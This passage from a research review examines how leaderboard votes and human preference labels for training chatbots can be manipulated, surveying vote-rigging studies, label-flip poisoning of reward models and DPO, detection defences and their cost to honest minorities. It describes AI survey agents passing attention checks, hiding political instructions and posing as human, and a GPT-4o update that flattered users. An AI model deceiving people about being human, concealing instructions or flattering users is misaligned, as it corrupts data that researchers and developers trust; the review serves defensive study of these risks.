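Votes on other models can help him too. Suppose models A and B have never been compared with each other, but each has won 60 of 100 comparisons with C, so their scores are equal. If ten dishonest voters then mark C as better than B, B's lead over C falls from 0.41 to 0.18, which puts A 0.22 ahead of B without any new votes on A. The third rater in the Borda example did the same thing when she claimed to prefer c and d to b.

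In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated attackers who try to raise one model's ranking by voting in every comparison, including those without that model. When the attacker always knew which models were being compared, 20,000 votes raised the model by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only on comparisons that included it. Smaller gains took only hundreds of votes. In a more realistic simulation, with 25 models and a classifier that sometimes misidentified them, the average gain was three to five places.

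*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to the Borda count and shows that an attacker can exploit it without recalculating the scores before each vote. On a public dataset of over 100,000 votes on 55 models, a simple voting rule raised models by up to 15 places. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes.

They also simulated two attacks that need no false votes. In one, the attacker votes honestly but writes prompts in a language that his model handles unusually well. In the other, he enters copies of a third model, which works because of another known weakness of the Borda count. Suppose 55 of 100 voters prefer B to A and the other 45 prefer A to B, so B wins by 55 points to 45. Then C is added, and A's supporters rank it between A and B while B's supporters rank it last. A now wins by 145 points to 110, although no voter has changed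 their mind about A and B. In the experiments, adding ten copies of the most helpful model usually raised the attacker's model by one to seven places, and in one case from 19th to fourth.

None of these studies cast false votes on the live site. Min and colleagues collected real replies from three models through Arena, and their classifier correctly identified 22 to 30 of the 30 replies in each test. This suggests the first step of the attack would work in practice, but the effect on the rankings is known only from simulations.

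### Why a few votes can decide first place

Researchers have looked for the votes on which a ranking depends. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that deleting two of 57,477 Arena votes would change which model came first. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, ran a different search on the same dataset and changed the top-ranked model by deleting five votes, flipping three or adding nine.

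This was possible because the top two models, both versions of GPT-4, were almost tied. The two votes that Huang and colleagues deleted were also unusual, because in each the second-placed model had lost to one ranked below 40th. Votes that contradict the current scores affect them most. If the second-placed model had a 90% chance of winning such a comparison, deleting a loss would move its score about nine times as far as deleting a win.

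An attacker may need more votes than this, because the researchers searched the finished dataset for the most influential changes, whereas a voter on Arena can only judge the comparisons the site offers. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed votes at random, even 30 changes hardly affected the overall order. Moving a model past its rival by more than the margin of error also took, on average, 13 times as many changes as putting it narrowly ahead.

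Rankings on MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions with expert raters, were much more robust. Changing the top model required deleting 92 of the 3,355 votes or flipping 46. Huang and colleagues suggest that the expert raters and better questions may explain this, though a wider gap between the top two models would have the same effect.

Flipping three labels can't reverse a reward model's output in this way, because a reward model doesn't pick a winner. Arena does, which makes it more like an election. But it gives better evidence than an election about the indirect effects of false labels, because it fits pairwise choices with the same kind of model that developers use in RLHF.

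### The operator's response and the position in 2026

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* describes the weakness its team reported to Arena in August 2024. Min and colleagues contacted Arena the following month. Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and a system for detecting malicious users. It worked with the first team on further defences, including logins and tests to distinguish people from bots. In a note published with the study in January 2025, Arena said it was not aware of any attempt to manipulate the leaderboard.

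Limits per account matter because the attacker needs so many prompts. Under a hypothetical limit of 50 prompts per account per day, the 206,000 prompts needed to move a model from fifth to first would take one account over 11 years, or 100 accounts about six weeks. The study estimated that, without any defences, the attack would cost about $440, nearly all of it for training the classifier. Logins and limits raise that cost by forcing the attacker to obtain many accounts, but they can't stop someone who pays real people to vote.

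A new model's rating is easier to manipulate than an established model's. LMArena lists a model once its rating has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes. If a model has won half of 1,000 comparisons against equally rated opponents, 50 false wins raise its rating by about 17 points on LMArena's scale. After 20,000 such comparisons, the same 50 false wins raise it by less than one point.

Two 2026 studies, one by Fleisig and colleagues and the other by Oyarhoseini and colleagues, show that Bradley-Terry leaderboards remain easy to manipulate once false votes enter the data. Both studies used past votes, so they did not measure how many false votes Arena's current checks would stop.

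A separate dispute concerns advantages that model developers can gain even if every vote is honest. Cohere, which also develops language models, analysed 2 million Arena comparisons from January 2024 to April 2025 and concluded that private testing and frequent appearances gave some companies an unfair advantage. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for users.

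Private testing can inflate a model's score through luck alone. If a company tests ten equally good versions and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest-scoring version will, on average, score about 15 points too high. LMArena's policy limits this advantage by marking a model's score as preliminary until the model has received enough new votes after its public release.

### Community Notes and the effect of publishing everything

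Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, is also a learned preference aggregator. Contributors write notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes as helpful or not. To decide which notes to show, X fits a model that explains each rating roughly as follows:

rating ≈ baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

X fits all these quantities from the ratings alone. If only one side likes a note, the model attributes that support mainly to the last term. The note's helpfulness score rises only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it well.

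In a simplified version with two equally large camps, ratings of 0 or 1 and a baseline of 0.5, a note's helpfulness is the average of its mean ratings in the two camps, minus 0.5. If everyone in one camp rates it 1 and everyone in the other rates it 0, its helpfulness is 0. With a cut-off of 0.4, a note that has one camp's full support also needs an average of at least 0.8 from the other. A coalition within one camp therefore can't promote a note by itself, however large it is, but it can block a note that everyone else likes by lowering its own camp's average from 1 to below 0.8. Preventing an outcome can also be easier than bringing one about in Borda and veto elections.

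X publishes the code and the ratings, with aliases in place of account names. A coalition can therefore test its plans on the real data, much like the fully informed manipulator Bartholdi and colleagues assumed. Outsiders can use the same files to look for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes in the same way, and refit the model without them to see which notes would change status. If the developer of a commercial chatbot keeps its raters' labels private, nobody outside the company can run these checks.

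### When feedback shifts a model without a manipulator

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse doubtful ideas. OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. It believed that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

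The users in this episode were rating answers they liked or disliked, and nobody needed to coordinate or lie, so it was not manipulation. The episode does show that user feedback can contribute to a noticeable change in a widely used chatbot, and that the developer's tests can miss the change before release. But the change reflected a tendency shared by a huge number of users, so it provides little evidence of how far a small coalition could move the same model.

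The episode also shows why it would be hard to prove that raters had deliberately skewed a dataset. If a chatbot became more favourable to nuclear power after a round of training, the cause might be a coalition of raters, a change in public opinion, ambiguous instructions to raters or a side effect of rewarding some other trait. To distinguish these, an investigator would need each rater's labels and some evidence of what the rater really thought. Developers seldom publish individual raters' labels, and evidence of their real views may exist only in private messages.

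The lack of public cases is weak evidence that manipulation doesn't happen, because a developer that caught a rater might dismiss her without telling anyone, and successful manipulators would have good reason to keep quiet. It is also weak evidence that manipulation happens unnoticed, because most paid annotators have little to gain from it. Arena's statement is somewhat more informative, since Arena could examine its voters' records, but it covers only the period up to January 2025 and what Arena could detect.

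### What checks on raters can detect

Developers commonly check a rater's work by comparing it with other people's answers. The rater in the earlier example labels 2,500 of 100,000 comparisons, 25 of them about nuclear power, and flips the 15 labels that would have favoured the careful answer. Because 60% of honest raters favour the careful answer on these questions, each flip lowers her chance of agreeing with another rater from 60% to 40%, and the 15 flips together reduce her expected total by about three agreements. If honest raters agree on 70% of all comparisons, she should have about 1,750 agreements, and chance alone typically moves that number up or down by about 23, far more than her flips do.

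The lie is easier to see if the developer looks only at the 25 comparisons about nuclear power. The lying rater agrees with another rater on about 10 of them, compared with 13 for a typical honest rater. But chance still shifts this count by about two or three, and a sincere supporter of nuclear power who always preferred the sloppy answer would produce the same result.

Questions with known answers are better at catching people who click at random. Someone guessing on 20 such questions with two options each has only about a 0.6% chance of getting at least 16 right. But a manipulator has no reason to answer them falsely. A test question needs an answer that nearly everyone accepts, which excludes the controversial subjects on which a rater is most likely to want to mislead.

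Developers can also give each pair to several people and record the majority's choice. If three people label a pair, one person's flipped label changes the result only when the other two disagree. That happens 48% of the time if opinion is split 60 to 40 and 18% of the time if it is split 90 to 10. Using three labelers triples the number of labels the developer has to buy, and it protects least where opinion is most divided.

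Arena-style systems can compare a user's whole voting record with how honest users would probably vote. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, a statistical test that did this detected a naive simulated attacker but not one who took the public ranking into account. Adding noise to the published scores made the second attacker detectable too, but it made the published ranking less accurate.

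Min and colleagues found similarly mixed results. Suspending accounts that kept giving the same response removed about 80% of the gain from one crude strategy. A second defense discarded votes for a model that had less than a 30% chance of winning, based on past results. With this defense, the more effective strategies still gained six or seven places, down from about ten.

### The cost to honest minorities

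A filter that removes surprising votes also removes honest ones. If honest users prefer one model to another in 75% of their votes, this filter deletes the other 25%, making the preference look unanimous.

The damage can easily exceed that of the manipulation. Suppose 1,000 people compare the careful and sloppy answers about nuclear power. Of these, 960 are honest, and a quarter of them prefer the sloppy answer. The other 40 are liars who all choose it too, so it gets 280 votes, 240 of them sincere. If every vote counts, the careful answer's share is 72%, compared with 75% among honest raters alone. If the developer deletes all 280 votes, the share rises to 100%, which is off by 25 points instead of 3. The deletion also removes six honest votes for every dishonest one.

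Majority voting has a milder version of this effect. If 10% of raters prefer an answer, it wins a majority in only 2.8% of groups of three. Weighting raters by how often they agree with others also reduces the influence of people with unusual views, whether or not they are sincere.

GPT-5.1, which Huang and colleagues used as a judge, classified the two Arena votes that decided first place as atypical of what users would prefer. The people who cast them may have been careless or dishonest, or they may have liked the weaker model's reply. An operator who deleted the votes as suspicious would change the winner without knowing which explanation was right.

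When manipulators are rare, statistical tests can also flag more honest users than manipulators. The voting-record test in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* flags an honest user about 1% of the time. If 100 of 100,000 users were manipulators, it would flag about 1,000 honest users and at most 100 manipulators. The true number of honest users flagged would probably be higher, because the calculation assumes that they all vote according to the same probabilities. Someone who judges models by their poetry or their Amharic, for example, may look suspicious because her needs are unusual.

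Huang and colleagues recommend collecting better information instead, for example by asking raters how confident they are or sending specialised questions to people who know the subject. The developer could learn more about a sincere minority from confidence ratings, but a dishonest rater would also have another way to exaggerate.

### Training that tolerates false labels

Some training methods are designed to limit the effect of false labels without identifying them. Pessimistic Median of MLEs, by Kleine Buening and colleagues, takes medians across raters. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* limits the influence of individual comparisons.

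In log-linear DPO, flipping a comparison's label changes the gradient by a fixed amount, so the developer can calculate before training how much each comparison could affect the model if its label were false. One version of the method removes the K comparisons with the largest possible effect, where K is the developer's estimate of the maximum number of flipped labels. Another version keeps them but gives them less weight. Because the calculation ignores which answer won, neither version singles out people who disagree with the majority.

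The main tests used 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, with 30% of the labels flipped. The table shows the Kullback-Leibler divergence between each trained policy and one trained on the original labels. The first attack flipped the labels of the comparisons with the largest possible effect. The second flipped labels to steer the policy towards a target, and for this attack the table compares versions that also penalise large changes in the weights.

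| Training method | Largest-effect flips | Flips aimed at a target policy |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons kept | 0.155 | 0.130 |
| 48,000 comparisons removed | 0.018 | 0.118 |
| Comparisons given less weight | 0.064 | 0.123 |

The defence worked very well against the first attack because the attacker flipped exactly the 48,000 comparisons that the method removes, so training used no false labels. Against the targeted attack, removing comparisons reduced the divergence by only 9%, and giving them less weight reduced it by 5%.

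The developer also has to choose K without knowing how many labels are false. If K is too low, the mathematical guarantee no longer applies. If K is too high, the method discards more honest labels than necessary, and it takes them from the pairs whose answers differ most, which may be the most informative.

Flipping 30% of labels is a severe test rather than an estimate of what happens in practice. On three datasets, the versions with the extra penalty came closer to the honest policy than ordinary DPO did when 20% to 30% of labels were false. With fewer false labels, the defence could distort the model more than the attack. This might well happen with one dishonest rater among 40, who supplies at most 2.5% of the labels.

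## Whether AI assistance lowers the barrier for an individual rater

A language model could advise the nuclear rater on how to label her own batch, or it could label comparisons for her under many other names. Advice probably adds little, because it mostly speeds up steps that were already easy. Labeling under other names could help a great deal, because her main weakness is that she is only one of many raters.

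### Working out which labels to change

An assistant can write and run the solvers described earlier, so a rater no longer needs to know how to program, and more people could attempt a calculated manipulation. But calculation was not the main obstacle, since the greedy search for label flips took a fraction of a millisecond in one test, and a rater who wants to push the model in one direction only has to sort her comparisons.

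An assistant might be more useful for avoiding side effects. In the earlier example, the pro-nuclear answers tended to be shorter, so the rater's flips also taught the model to prefer brevity. A program could look for flips whose side effects cancel out. But she has only about 15 labels on nuclear power worth flipping. She can choose ten of the 15 in 3,003 ways, which may be enough to balance a trait or two but not dozens. Each flip she leaves out also reduces her influence somewhat.

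Researchers have hardly measured whether language models can find a lie that helps them by themselves. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a test with 600 small elections under five voting rules. Each election has five voters and three to five candidates. The model plays one voter, sees the other four ballots and submits its own. No election allows more than 120 possible ballots, so a program can try them all and record which ones would help. At least one lie works in only half of the elections.

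The paper gives no results for language models, and no later scores appear to be public. It does calculate that in elections where some lie works, a random ballot succeeds 22% of the time, ranging from 13% under Borda to 30% under Instant Runoff. But random ballots improve the winner by an average of only 0.05 places in the voter's own ranking, compared with 1.26 for the best ballot, because many of them elect someone she likes less than the candidate who would win if she voted honestly.

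Even a low score on this test would be weak evidence that an assistant couldn't help a rater. The test limits each reply to 256 tokens, too few to work through 120 ballots in writing. A model that failed under that limit might still be able to write the short program that succeeds.

Experiments in a related setting suggest that language models often report their preferences honestly but sometimes lie even when lying can't help. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash apply for jobs and school places by submitting ranked lists. The models reported honestly more often than people had in a comparable experiment, both under deferred acceptance, a procedure in which an honest list is always the applicant's best choice, and under a variant that sometimes rewards lying.

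The models did worse under top trading cycles, another procedure in which lying never helps. If every list is honest, it always gives an efficient result, meaning that no applicant could get a better place without making another worse off. In some settings, over half of the results were inefficient, so at least one applicant in each of those markets must have misreported with nothing to gain. Hoshino and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off, and a current assistant may well do better. But a rater who followed advice of this quality could lie against her own interests.

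*Nash without Numbers* (2026) analyses 115 elections in which groups of four chose a leader. In about 70% of them, at least one member missed an opportunity to gain by voting differently, judging by members' stated preferences. An AI assistant might find such gains where a person would overlook them. But a single vote often decides the result in a group of four, whereas a rater has to find gains in a model trained on thousands of other labels.

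### Predicting how other people label

The rater doesn't know how others will label, but a language model can offer a prediction. Conitzer and colleagues had already warned against relying on such ignorance to prevent manipulation, comparing it to computer security through obscurity.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives some idea of how good these predictions are. The researchers collected real conversations in which a user pointed out a problem with an answer. Two models, one large and one small, each revised the answers both with and without the user's feedback. For the cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the problem, the researchers asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better. It chose the corrected one in 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's.

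These figures probably understate how well a language model would predict ordinary labels. The cases were hard by design, because a model had already failed to fix the answer unaided, and the judge could declare a tie. The same judge had decided which revisions fixed the problem, and on real conversations those decisions agreed only weakly with a human check. In a cleaner test, where researchers had planted the errors, the judge chose the corrected answer in 55% of cases for the large model and 81% for the small one. Still, both tests suggest that predictions are least reliable when a user has noticed something the model misses.

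A rater also needs to know how divided opinion is, which is harder than guessing the majority's choice. Hoshino and colleagues review earlier attempts to simulate survey respondents with language models. Some accurately reproduced the opinions of particular social groups, but in others the simulated answers clustered around the middle and were less diverse than real ones.

An error in the assistant's predicted split could badly mislead the rater. When 1,000 labels split 600 to 400, flipping 101 of them reverses the result. If the assistant predicts a split of 900 to 100, she will think she needs to flip 401 and may give up. Even an accurate prediction wouldn't include the developer's settings or the number of other labels that bear on the same question.

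Automation helps more with studying the finished chatbot. To detect a small rise in pro-nuclear answers, the rater in the earlier example needed about 26,000 answers in total. Reading them at a minute each would take her about 11 working weeks. A language model could classify them in a small fraction of the time, though she still wouldn't know what had caused the change.

### One person with many accounts

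A single rater in a team of 4,000 can't reverse a 60–40 majority, but someone who controlled 667 of the accounts could. Before language models, producing plausible work from those accounts would have required hundreds of people or a bot that simple checks could catch. The best evidence on whether this has changed comes from online surveys, which recruit from some of the same pools of workers as labelling projects.

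*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that answers surveys in the character of an invented person. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which researchers use to catch careless people and simple bots. It also followed political instructions without revealing them. When Westwood told it to favour the Republicans, it chose their 2028 candidate in 97% of trials, up from 38%, while the mix of party memberships it reported hardly changed.

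Westwood also examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, averaging about 1,600 respondents each. Between 10 and 52 false respondents would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead. So few were needed because the race was close, as with the two nearly tied models at the top of Arena's ranking. If one candidate had led by 60% to 40%, it would have taken about 320. 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* puts the agent's cost at about five cents per survey, compared with the $1.50 a person is typically paid.

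An attacker would also have to create the accounts and get the survey company to select them, as Westwood acknowledges. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, consider this the harder part. They argue that completing one survey doesn't show that an agent could last long on a platform that verifies identities, tracks devices and compares each participant's behaviour over time. One of the five works for the survey company Prolific and another has advised it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. But Westwood's experiments didn't test whether an agent could get past these checks, and the objection applies equally to a developer that manages its own raters.

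In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tested both AI agents and respondents on real platforms. They gave the five most effective of 12 tests for AI use to 893 respondents on seven platforms. The share who failed at least one test ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Among 211 people who took the survey in person, 2.4% failed, so the Prolific sample may have included few AI agents or none.

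The researchers also asked outside experts to build agents that could escape detection. The tests caught every agent whose designer hadn't seen the tests. One designer knew all five tests and could practise on them. The survey's tests never caught that designer's agent, although the designer left one of the five tests out of the attempt. The agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with about eight for a person, and cost $6.23 for every $1 it earned.

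That price would deter a rater who only wants the dollar, but someone who wants to change a chatbot might still pay it. If labelling a batch of 25 comparisons cost the same $6.23, then 667 batches would cost about $4,200. An activist group could afford that, and it would be a very small expense for a company promoting a product. It would be harder to obtain 667 accounts that the developer accepts as different people. The attacker would also need to know the developer's tests, which Zhang and colleagues recommend changing regularly for this reason.

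Published estimates of AI use differ widely, partly because studies count different things. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people in July and August 2025 and checked their answers for signs of AI help, such as pasted text. A study funded by Prolific, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, used the company's own detection tool on about 5,200 responses.

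| Source | What it counts | Mechanical Turk | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | People who seem to have used AI for written answers | over 80% | under 10% (Prolific) |
| Zhang and colleagues | People who fail at least one of five AI tests | 41% | 6% (Prolific) to 20% (Qualtrics) |
| Prolific's study, in Retraction Watch | Responses that the tool flags as probably not human | about 16% | under 1% (12 companies) |

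In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Mechanical Turk used language models for a summarising task. That figure is now mainly of historical interest because Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, and its results seem to be a poor guide to other platforms.

None of the methods is conclusive. Westwood objected that outsiders can't check Prolific's tool and that the company has a financial stake in the result. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. People copy text for many reasons, so that figure may overstate AI use.

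Hardly any of this activity is manipulation. *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026) points out that people who use these agents are trying to earn a few dollars and have no interest in steering the results. The estimates therefore show how easily AI-written answers get into the data, but not how often people use them to push an opinion.

How much AI adds to a rater's influence depends on how hard it is to get another account. On a team of 40 hired annotators, a rater would need to hold seven of the jobs to reverse a 60–40 majority, and an AI assistant can't attend seven interviews for her. An open feedback button is much easier to manipulate. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes an open survey that received 32 responses in its first three weeks. The total jumped to 2,334 in the fourth week, and the researchers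 suspected that AI had generated most of the responses. They noticed because they had expected about 60. The operator of a chatbot with millions of users might not notice 2,300 extra votes, although limits per account would slow down anyone trying to cast them.

### Refusals and tests for AI

Some assistants decline this kind of work. Xu and Malkin tested browser agents from Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, which often identified themselves as AI and refused to take surveys meant for people. Westwood's results suggest that such refusals are easy to overcome. One of his questions asked humans to type one number and language models another. With his instructions, the main model gave the human answer every time, and so did seven of nine others.

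Refusals offer even less protection against a rater who only wants advice. She can ask an assistant which of two answers is more favourable to nuclear power, a question with many honest uses. The assistant can't tell from the question that she plans to report the one it picks as the answer she thinks is better.

Tests for AI use also work less well on labels than on written answers. The most effective test used by Zhang and colleagues relies on how people type, but a rater who clicks on the better answer types nothing. Their tests may also miss people who consult an assistant and then respond themselves. Other tests, such as instructions in transparent text that only software reads, could still catch a fully automated rater.

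Asking people not to use AI can help with honest workers. Xu and Malkin detected no AI use when they did this on Prolific, but a manipulator would ignore the request.

### Many raters with the same assistant

Raters who use AI just to save time could distort a reward model more than a lone manipulator does. Suppose ten of the 40 raters let the same assistant choose for them, and it always picks the careful answer about nuclear power. The split among 1,000 labels then changes from 600–400 to 700–300, which raises the careful answer's lead from 0.41 to 0.85. If the assistant always picked the sloppy answer, the split would become 450–550 and the sloppy answer would lead. The ten raters affect the result as a coalition would, although none of them wants to change it and they may never have spoken.

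This kind of agreement can be easy to notice if raters label the same pairs. On questions where opinion is split 60 to 40, two independent raters agree only about half the time, while two who copy the same assistant would always agree. A developer who collects only one label per pair can't make this comparison. Majority voting doesn't solve the problem, because if two of a pair's three raters copy the same assistant, the third rater's label never changes the result.

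Researchers notice similar answers in written work. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written responses from online workers. Of the 44 who had seen AI-generated answers, 14 had recognised them partly because different workers' answers were so alike. More experienced researchers were more likely to report seeing such answers, which suggests that some less experienced researchers had missed them. AI-generated labels would be harder to recognise, since labels contain no style or phrasing.

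A manipulator with many accounts faces the same problem. If she gives the same answers to the same questions from every account, a developer can find the accounts by looking for unusual agreement. She could vary the answers on other subjects and lie only about nuclear power, much as Westwood's agent kept its reported party membership while changing its other answers. But if she also varies the answers on nuclear power enough to make the accounts look independent, she weakens their effect.

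### When AI supplies or checks the labels

AI also reduces human raters' influence, because a language model often supplies the labels instead. Suppose a language model labels 90,000 of 100,000 comparisons and 40 people split the rest equally. Each person's share falls from 2.5% to 0.25%. Suppose also that the model picks the careful answer in 60% of its comparisons about nuclear power. Even if all 40 people always chose the sloppy answer, it would win only 46% of all comparisons on that topic.

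Human labels can regain influence if the developer uses them to set up the AI labeller. Suppose the developer uses 1,000 human labels to choose between two versions of the labeller's instructions. The two versions give different answers on 100 of the comparisons, and the human labels favour the first version in 52 of those. Flipping three labels would make the second version win by 51 to 49, and the AI would then use it to label all 90,000 comparisons. One of 40 raters would see only two or three of the 100 comparisons, so she would probably need at least one accomplice. But as on Arena, a few labels can decide the result if the two versions are nearly tied.

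Someone who wants to change the chatbot may do better to target the AI labeller than the raters. An employee who edits the labeller's instructions could affect more labels than any rater. Outsiders might try to influence the labeller's training data or write answers that it overrates. These would be attacks on a model or on the developer's staff, and a rater's job gives her no special access to either.

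Developers may still want people to label the cases that AI gets wrong. In the real conversations studied by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, user feedback raised the share of problems fixed by the large model from 70% to 89%, and by the small model from 26% to 53%. The remaining human raters would then work mostly on comparisons where the developer has no reliable AI answer to check theirs against.

This also limits the use of AI to audit labels. An AI auditor can read every comparison, which no human supervisor has time to do, and flag labels that differ from its own. But in the hard cases above, the judge failed to choose the corrected answer between 46% and 66% of the time. Deleting every flagged label would therefore also remove honest labels from people who had noticed something the auditor missed.

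### The comparison that is still missing

No published experiment appears to have tested whether raters with an AI assistant can steer a trained model better than raters without one. The studies of survey agents measure whether AI can pass as a person, and the studies of strategic voting measure whether it can work out a dishonest vote when it has full information. Neither group of studies measures how much AI assistance would help an individual rater.

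In the experiment closest in design, reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to donate to charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed how people divided the money. But these participants weren't trying to mislead anyone or solve a technical problem, so the result is weak evidence about whether AI would help a rater who already has a goal.

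A similar design could show whether AI assistance lowers the barrier for an individual rater. Researchers could give each rater the same goal, pay her according to how far her labels move a small reward model towards it, and let a random half of the raters use an assistant. They should also include a rater who marks the pro-nuclear answer as better every time. If raters with an assistant couldn't beat that crude strategy, which needs no AI, the assistance would be of little use to a manipulator.
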